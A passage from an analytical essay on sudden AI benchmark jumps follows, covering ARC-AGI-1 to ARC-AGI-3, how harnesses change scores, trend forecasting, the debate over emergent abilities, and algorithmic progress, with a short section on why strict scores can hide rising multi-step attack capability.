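If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some but not all of the time.

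Habits such as checking a step or dropping a failed idea become more common if the attempts that include them succeed more often, so nobody has to write out reasoning for the model to copy. AlphaGo's self-play network improved the same way, with a won game as the reward.

This training makes test-time compute far more useful. GPT-2 had scored lower on MATH when it wrote out its steps, but a reasoning model can go back and correct an early mistake. On a grid puzzle, it can propose a rule, find that it fails on the second example, and try another. Each of o3's attempts was 56,000 tokens long, about the length of a short novel.

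OpenAI did not publish the details of o3's training. ARC Prize speculated that a second model guided o3's search through possible lines of reasoning, and thought that o3 relied on reasoning written and labelled by people. The basic method described here doesn't require a second model or human-written reasoning.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The version of o3 released to the public in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

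OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and other products. It could use less computation per answer, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on the puzzles. Because these changes came together, the drop does not show how much of the preview's score came from the practice puzzles and how much from computation.

The released model still kept about two thirds of the preview's gain over GPT-4o. It roughly matched the best specialised systems of the 2024 contest, although it was a general-purpose product. Its training data probably included some of the puzzles published online.

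### Was Chollet right?

ARC Prize took o3's result as support for Chollet's argument. In its view, GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with any amount of extra computation, and o3 succeeded because it put together a new program in ordinary language for each puzzle. This fits the earlier results, since every method that had scored above 20% also adapted to each puzzle, by searching for a program or by further training.

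But o3 was closer to the approach Chollet had doubted than to the one he had recommended, because it was still a language model producing one token after another. Its "programs" were chains of reasoning, which, as ARC Prize acknowledged, a computer cannot run and check as it can code. If any long chain of reasoning counts as a search for programs, it is hard to see how any language model's success could have counted against his view.

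Some observers doubt that the models learned general reasoning. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a developer's blog post, argues that they learned to solve this kind of puzzle, probably from large amounts of synthetic training data. Its main evidence is that models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 initially did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly describes newer methods as overpowering the test.

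Beger and colleagues checked whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. They had five leading models write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the public training puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

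Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, as with the 12 photographs in Asirra. A model that passes each test 85% of the time, independently, passes all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues also ran most of the models at low reasoning settings and did not give the five tests to people. Their results are good evidence that a model can produce a correct grid without fully grasping the rule, but weaker evidence that people would do much better.

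Chollet's narrow claim, that simply enlarging the models of 2020 to 2024 would not solve the puzzles, fits the record well. His broader doubts about language models fit it less well, because a language model with further training solved most of the puzzles six months after the podcast interview. Even the narrow claim was little help to forecasters, who could not use it to predict when a new method would arrive.

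### Small networks that score well

Later work showed that a program other than a large language model could solve nearly half of the puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network that improves its answer over repeated passes, with one part working slowly on the overall plan and another quickly on the details. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, scored about 45% using a single network of about 7 million parameters in place of the two parts. On each pass, it updates a draft answer and a separate set of numbers that serve as working notes.

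In 2026, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reported almost the same score from a small transformer, the standard network design behind language models. Training it from scratch took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The transformer beat the Hierarchical Reasoning Model without using repeated passes, which casts doubt on the idea that repeated passes explain the small networks' success. How the network represented a puzzle mattered more. The score fell to 24% when the network had no separate learned code for each puzzle, or when it received each square's position as a place in a single line.

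The 67 cents works out to about a sixth of a cent for each of the 400 public test puzzles, while o3's $26 per puzzle is some 15,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair to both models. The small transformer can only solve these puzzles, and it trained on the examples from all the test puzzles together before answering any. When it trained on one puzzle at a time, its score fell to 20%. Its developer could also look at the public puzzles while designing it, whereas o3's scores come from unpublished ones. But the 67 cents includes all of the small transformer's training, while the $26 excludes o3's.

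Parameter counts can also mislead. According to the same developer, the Tiny Recursive Model's parameter count of 7 million leaves out more than 100 million weights that store information about individual puzzles. Both small networks also scored only 7% to 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its grids look like those in ARC-AGI-1, but a puzzle may combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. ARC Prize had expected the preview version of o3 might score below 30%, and the released version scored below 3%. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

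A year later the winning score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won and that three other teams also passed 85%, the target nobody had reached in the two previous contests.

Entries had to run without internet access and with limited computing power, so contestants could not use the strongest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit on four graphics cards. Several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step then inspected and revised their answers. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together rather than to any single one.

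This jump was hard to predict from contest results alone, because there was only one earlier winning score. Commercial models' scores were a better guide. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026, five months before the contest results came out, and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller relative of Frieder's model, scored 42.4% by itself in August, well above the previous year's winning score.

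Small networks also improved. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. It ran alongside a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, in which an AI system must discover the rules of a game by playing it.

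## ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short video games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.51%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The model and the games were the same both times, so the gap reflects the harness.

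### Games without stated rules

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks a square. The game pauses between turns. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned earlier. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar conventions such as green for "go", so general knowledge helps little.

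According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize sums this up by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people collectively but does not mean that any one person could finish them all.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. This set is called semi-private because the games pass through the developers' servers during a test, which creates a small risk of leaks. The remaining 55 are fully private, and ARC Prize uses them for its contest.

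### Scoring by the number of moves

A system has to finish levels in few moves to score well. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many moves they took and uses the person in the middle as the baseline. If the baseline is h moves and the AI system takes a moves, then:

level score = (the smaller of h/a and 1.15)²

A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. Reasoning and calculation between moves do not lower the score.

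Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. Systems must play the levels in order, so one that fails to complete the second level can earn at most 6.7% for that game. The overall score is the average across games.

This formula can turn steady improvement into a steep rise in scores, much as the 12-photo rule did for Asirra. A system that halves its moves quadruples its score, until the system nears the human baseline. A system that gets past a single obstacle can also go on to later levels, which are worth more.

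A score of 100% is also well above ordinary human play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### Below 1% at launch

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with about 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. ARC Prize wrote that it knew of no other general test of AI agents that was still unsaturated.

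With scores this low, the models must have failed to finish nearly every level, not just taken too many moves. ARC Prize stops a run once the system has used five times the human number of moves on a level, and a level finished on the last permitted move still earns about 4%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by the next two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. The most common failure was noticing what a move did without working out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it had to aim the container before dipping. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then failed the second level, which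 required understanding it correctly.

Earlier results had suggested that these scores understated what AI systems could do. In a preview contest in 2025, a small neural network that learned which moves changed the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games. A team at Duke University had built a harness that let a language model run Python code to look up its earlier moves. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness and 0% without it, though on another game it scored 0% either way.

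ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the screen and use the controls, but that specially built harnesses did not carry over to unfamiliar games. It therefore kept those harnesses off its official leaderboard, but it expected good general ideas from harnesses to end up in the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning.

### Two settings that tripled a score

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The result puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a far longer game. OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and traced much of the poor result to two features of ARC Prize's harness.

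The harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the history could hold only about 42 screens. People need about 50 moves for one of the longer public levels, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

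OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long history. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Retained reasoning lets a model form a theory on one move and test it on the next. Compaction helps over longer stretches because a finding such as "this key rotates the block" takes only a few words, but the screens that support it take thousands of characters. OpenAI published only a combined result, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed. The company stood to benefit from a higher score, but the large reduction in text supports its explanation that Sol had been repeating work.

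### Harnesses that write down the rules

Other developers went further and had the model write each game's rules as a computer program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such harness, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which squares form objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each move changes the objects, and checks the predictions against the results of moves it has already made. When they match, it uses the program to plan.

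Having the model write a program that predicts the game addresses the most common failure in ARC Prize's analysis, because a program has to state a general rule, and a wrong rule soon produces a wrong prediction. The scoring formula also rewards this approach, because a model can test a thousand plans in its program without using any moves in the game, then make only the ten moves of the best plan.

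The strongest models may not need the program. GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished every public level in a coding harness that kept the model's theory of the game as ordinary text.

NVIDIA (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in a harness called AVO and scored 100% on the public set, finishing all 183 levels. AVO keeps a lasting memory, can write and run code, and has a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics processors, and says it changed only the tools and evaluation specific to the new task.

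Keeping a long record doesn't have to take many tokens. Strands Agents, which makes a general kit for building agents, reported 99.95%. The method behind its harness keeps the history in an outside file and looks up only the relevant parts. It used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that Schema and another specialised harness needed for similar scores.

| Model | Plainer harness | Fuller harness |
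|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3%, public games | 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, public games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3%, public games | 95.4% with Schema, public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2%, semi-private games | 100% with AVO, public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, semi-private games | 99.9% with retained reasoning, semi-private games |

Scores on the public games call for caution because harness designers can study those games first. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem by releasing a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Schema and AVO work quite differently, but a perfect score on the public games cannot show how they would do on a game their designers had never seen.

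Developers also ran most of these tests themselves. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a different model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. If a system scores 100% on a game half the time and 0% otherwise, it averages 50%, but the better of two attempts averages 75%. Still, a second attempt of the same quality can at most double an average score, which would take Sol from 13.3% to 26.6%. Most of the rise to 95.4% must have come from something else.

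NVIDIA's comparison also appears to use scores from two different sets of games. Its 30% baseline matches Opus 5's official score, which comes from the semi-private games, while its 100% comes from the public ones. It is unclear which set is harder. The technical report describes the private games as significantly harder, but ARC Prize's testing policy now says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol did better on the public set, which fits the technical report's description.

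### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra gave a cleaner comparison, because ARC Prize itself ran the model in two harnesses on games that it had not published. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to retain the private reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

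| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,000 | 98.4% for $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,000 | 98.4% for $19,000 |

ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so differences of about a point in the last column mean little. The gap between the columns is far too large to be noise. A leak of the semi-private games could not easily explain it either, since the model was the same in both columns.

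With the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score considerably. It also lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. Effort probably matters more with the standard harness because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game from its notes on every move, and longer thinking helps with that.

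TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months from a change of model alone.

Part of the improvement seems to come from Astra doing some of Schema's work unprompted. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as short logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

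ARC Prize called the result a step change but did not accept it as proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as people do. The games are small, closed worlds where the same move always has the same effect, and most real work is less predictable.

### Which harness is the fair one

ARC Prize argues that models should be tested with a plain harness, so that the benchmark measures the model and not the ingenuity of the people who built software for it. People take the test at a test centre with no briefing and no special tools, so a model should get neither. Using the same harness for every model also makes their scores easier to compare.

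The same harness can affect models differently. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT runs them that way. People in the test centre could also remember their thinking from earlier moves. The plain harness may also have differed between models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

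Chollet, who also designed ARC-AGI-3, responded that official scores should exclude results from any harness that was made for ARC-AGI-3 or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction seems right. Under it, the adapter's 99.9% is a legitimate score for Astra, while Schema's 95.4% for Sol belongs in a separate list. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels them separately.

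The best harness depends on what the score is for. A plain harness is useful for studying how much a model can do without help. Finding out what people could achieve with the model requires the strongest harness available. A safety margin based on the plain harness could disappear when someone builds a better one, even if the model stays the same.

### Contest systems that run offline

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible entry to score 100%. Entries must run offline, as they did for ARC-AGI-2.

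At the end of June, the leading entry came from Tufa Labs. ARC Prize reports that it used an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing and running Python code. The team found that adding hand-made tools made the model play worse. Another prize-winner found that results on the public games did not predict the contest leaderboard well, which is further reason to be careful with public scores.

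By December, Frieder had reached 75.56% on that leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. His system is closely related to the one he built for ARC-AGI-2 and uses the same compressed language model. It tries a few moves at a time to test an idea about the game. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

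This score is better evidence than a public-set score would be that a harness can help on games its designer has not seen. It is also higher than the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, scored with the standard harness. But Frieder built the system for this contest, so the score is weaker evidence of how the approach would work on other kinds of task.

### A forecast from two scores

By July, a forecaster had two record scores from which to predict September's. A straight line would be a poor choice, because it eventually passes 100%. A common alternative is to extend the trend in log-odds:

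log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount on this scale, so a rise from 0.5% to 1% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. Predictions made on this scale cannot exceed 100%.

The launch score of 0.51% has log-odds of −5.27, and Sol's 7.8% has −2.47. That is a gain of 2.80 in about three and a half months, or 0.80 a month. By 3 September, some 1.85 months later, the trend gives:

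−2.47 + 0.80 × 1.85 = −0.99

This converts back to a score of about 27%. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, more than twice the forecast. But the trend would have reached 62.7% around the end of October, so Astra was only about two months early.

A straight line through the same two scores predicts only about 12% for September, and Astra's score came about two years earlier than that line predicts. A forecaster can't tell from two scores which curve fits better, because any curve with two adjustable numbers passes through both points exactly. That also leaves no scatter from which to estimate the likely error.

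The choice of points matters just as much. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out between the two records and scored below the launch figure, so a forecaster looking at the trend then would have seen no progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% on 24 July, already above the level forecast for September. If Opus 5 replaces Sol as the second point, the gain is about 1.11 a month and the forecast for 3 September becomes 66%.

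That is very close to Astra's actual score, but the match is mostly luck. Moving one endpoint by about two weeks raised the forecast from 27% to 66%, and the new trend is still based on two points. It also compares models from different companies, whose scores may have depended on how well ARC Prize's harness suited them.

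## How sudden the jumps were and what caused them

The ARC-AGI-3 forecast depended heavily on which two scores it used. Most of the other cases have a similar weakness, because the record before the jump was short or mixed different kinds of systems. The table gives a range when the choice of trend matters. Mathematics has two rows, one for each benchmark.

| Case | Why people thought it out of reach | Earlier record | How far ahead of the trend |
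|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 | Expert judgement, and theory about what networks can learn | Two yearly contests | about 2.5 years |
| Go, 2016 | Expert judgement, and the failure of chess methods | About one dan a year, then slower | 0 to 4 years |
| Protein structure, 2018–2020 | Slow scores, and a belief that physics was necessary | Twelve contests | 12 years in 2018; 38 in 2020, or 1 if the trend includes 2018 |
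| MATH, 2022 | Extrapolation from model size | Four sizes of one model | about 3 years ahead of forecasters |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025–2026 | Mathematicians' judgement | A few scores on a faulty version | no usable trend |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | Argument in principle about language models | 0% to 5% in four years for GPT models, faster for contest entries | under 1 year to 56 years |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Scores below 1% at launch | Two records | 2 months to 2 years |

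Only the protein record is long enough to leave little doubt that a trend broke. The range for ARC-AGI-1 is wide because one trend is based on OpenAI's GPT models, which were hardly improving at the puzzles, and another is based on the specialised systems from the 2024 contest.

Chollet and the MATH paper were largely right that larger models of the same kind would not be enough, but forecasting when the benchmarks would fall also required predicting when the methods would change. The pessimism in the expert poll on telling cats from dogs was less justified, since Golle refuted it with existing tools.

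### What changed in each case

| Case | Method | Computation | Data | Harness | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Old ideas plus new training techniques | Large: graphics processors | Large: 1.2 million labelled pictures | None | Little |
| Go | Large | Large | Human games helped but proved unnecessary | None | Networks that beat GNU Go without search, 2014 |
| Protein structure | Largest | Modest | Essential, but mostly not new | None | The first AlphaFold, 2018 |
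| MATH | Voting among written solutions | Little from size, more from repeated attempts | Largest: mathematical text | Little | A small model that gained from extra exercises |
| FrontierMath | Reasoning training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Some | o3's score on the easier tiers |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Large: reasoning training | Some, from more attempts | Practice puzzles, effect unknown | Little | Contest systems at 43% and 55.5% |
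| ARC-AGI-3 | Large: a better model, details undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Large | A harness that scored 97.1% on one game |

The entries are judgements, and MATH is the only benchmark where the rise can be roughly divided among its causes. The record there rose by 43.4 points, from 6.9% to 50.3%. Using a larger model, PaLM, added 1.9 points (4% of the rise), training it on mathematical text added 24.8 (57%), and majority voting added 16.7 (38%).

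The split would look different if Google had added the improvements in another order. Voting does little for a model that rarely finds the right answer, so it would probably have added less without the mathematical text. When one cause increases the effect of another, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. The same problem arises with ARC-AGI-3, where a fuller harness added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score but only 25 to GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the games were different. It also arises in Go, where AlphaGo's networks made graphics processors useful.

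Most of the early warnings were results that did not set records. The Go networks of 2014 were much weaker than the best programs, and the small model that improved with extra exercises still scored only 5.4% on MATH. The exception is AlphaFold, which set a record on the main benchmark in 2018, two years before the larger jump.

### The debate on emergent abilities

Some researchers think language models' scores can jump once the models are large enough, without any change of method. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tasks that need such an ability stay near chance up to a certain model size and then climb steeply, so nobody could predict the climb by extending the smaller models' scores.

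GPT-3's arithmetic is a well-known example. The model began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- or five-digit numbers at 175 billion. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the problem. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested, so a larger model was enough.

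Some techniques also start to help only when models reach a certain size. Wei and colleagues report that writing out intermediate steps improved answers only in models of about 100 billion parameters. This is consistent with GPT-2's result on MATH, where its score dropped when the model wrote out its solutions.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules create many of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others:

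chance of a fully correct answer = p⁵

average number of wrong digits = 5 × (1 − p)

As p, the chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The cat-and-dog test worked the same way with 12 photographs. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with p at 30% gets only about one answer in 400 fully right and would probably score zero on 100 questions.

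Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting the corrections each one needed, and the same answers showed steady improvement instead of a jump. They also added more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance when only fully correct answers counted.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps on Wei's list appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The researchers produced jumps in image networks that had been improving smoothly by requiring several correct classifications in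 a row.

The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules anyway. The rescored arithmetic is better evidence because only the scoring changed. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible. They also point out that chance will produce some apparent jumps among the 88,000 combinations of 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families.

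### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that strict scoring is often appropriate, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is unhelpful. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict when the strict score will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In one task, which involved converting phonetic symbols, even the smoother measure's curve bent sharply.

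*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports similar bends on two collections of multiple-choice exams. It plots models' exam results during training against their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Results improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, under both ordinary marking and the Brier score.

Luck in training may explain other jumps. Developers usually train one model of each size, but for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well and another that did badly. The groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous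 measure of error.

The share of successful models grew gradually with size. If that share is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, a developer who trains one model of each size has about a one-in-four chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes. The ability would then appear to emerge suddenly at the third size.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on text that included some exam questions. Only some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while a model three times larger did so every time.

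Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the network in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability it assigned to the right digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The jump came at a different point in each run, and earlier on average in larger models.

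The jump coincided with a change in attention, which determines what parts of the text influence each other. Some of the network's attention units had begun to draw on the place where the sequence had appeared before. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 such units into the version saved just before the jump, and this recovered most of the missing ability. This is good evidence that the model really changed, though only for tiny models and simple tasks.

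Training may generally be less random than these experiments suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites a comparison in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across training runs, although a few runs differed substantially.

Researchers have made some progress on predicting when abilities will appear, as Wei had asked for. Training a model further on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this effect changes with the amount of extra training, researchers could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That gives up to a year's notice to a developer that quadruples its training computation every year. Changes inside a model might also give early warning, but most of the evidence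 for this comes from looking back at finished training runs.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that the dispute over scoring misses the point. He considers a network's abilities emergent because nobody can derive them from the behaviour of its individual units. Even if he is right, this does not help predict when an ability will appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still described researchers as divided over how unpredictable these jumps are.

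### Which explanation fits which case

Greater model size alone does not explain any of the six cases. PaLM was close to a direct test of size alone, since it was large but scored only 8.8% on MATH. Size may still have been necessary. Writing out steps leads small models into errors, so reasoning models probably depend on an ability that appeared as models grew.

All-or-nothing scoring explains much of the apparent collapse of the cat-and-dog test. The scoring formula also steepened the rise on ARC-AGI-3. MATH gives no partial credit either. If a typical problem takes five independent steps, the success rate per step only has to rise from 62% to 80% for the score to rise from 8.8% to 33.6%. The scoring makes the gain look more dramatic, but the underlying improvement came from training on mathematical text.

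The scoring method cannot explain the sudden jump in the protein results. The GDT score gives partial credit for every atom that is roughly in place, yet AlphaFold's jump is the best supported of the six. Scores could also rise gradually in the ImageNet contest, which scored each photograph separately, and in Go, where ratings rise with a player's share of wins.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends other checks besides a graded score, such as looking at easy and hard tasks separately and varying the prompt. The first matters for o3's 25% on FrontierMath. ARC Prize similarly varied the harness on ARC-AGI-3.

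Nobody outside the companies can say how much luck in training contributed to the jumps. Checking would require training the same large model from scratch several times, and developers rarely publish such comparisons.

### When harm is all-or-nothing

A jump that comes from strict scoring can still matter if the real outcome is just as strict. Suppose an attacker has to complete ten steps in a row and cannot retry:

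| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The danger rises steeply even though the attacker's skill improves smoothly. A tester who counts only completed attacks would find almost none from a model that already succeeds at 60% of the steps. Testers need both kinds of score here, because the strict score measures what matters, as Wei argues, and a graded score would give earlier warning, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue.

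The average over all steps can also mislead. A model that always succeeds at nine of the ten steps and never at the tenth averages 90% but completes no attacks. If a later model also learns the tenth step, the success rate for whole attacks rises from zero to 100%, while the average rises by only ten points. Testers would have to record each step separately to see that the earlier model failed at only one.

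Real attackers can often retry, or get a person to do the step the model cannot, so the danger starts earlier than the table suggests.

### How much progress comes from better methods

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that better methods halved the training computation needed to reach a given level of text prediction about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Growth in computation contributed even more to overall performance than better methods did.

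*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a few large improvements account for most of the progress, although a steady halving suggests many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models one at a time. Together, the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, while earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain over the period. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, the network design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers over the older design grows with the amount of computation.

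Gains of this kind are easy to underestimate from a small trial. Suppose a new method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. If the advantage is a factor of 2 in the trial, it will be a factor of 64 in a training run with 100,000 times as much computation. A forecaster who assumed the factor would stay at 2 would see the large model's performance as a jump.

Other improvements come after the main training run. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training computation would match the gains from techniques such as better prompts, tools, further training and choosing among several answers. Most techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Further training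 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Someone who tracks only the size of new training runs would miss these gains, as the harness results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate.

Progress may also have sped up. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best models' scores rose almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But the index has no natural unit, and it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as models improve. People also design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the tests could look like a change in the pace of progress.

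### Cases picked because they fell

The six cases cannot show how often benchmarks fall suddenly, because they were chosen for having fallen. A fair estimate would start with a list of difficult benchmarks made before anyone knew the results. Wei and colleagues made something close to such a list in 2022, when they counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Checking later results on every task on that list would be more informative than adding another famous case.

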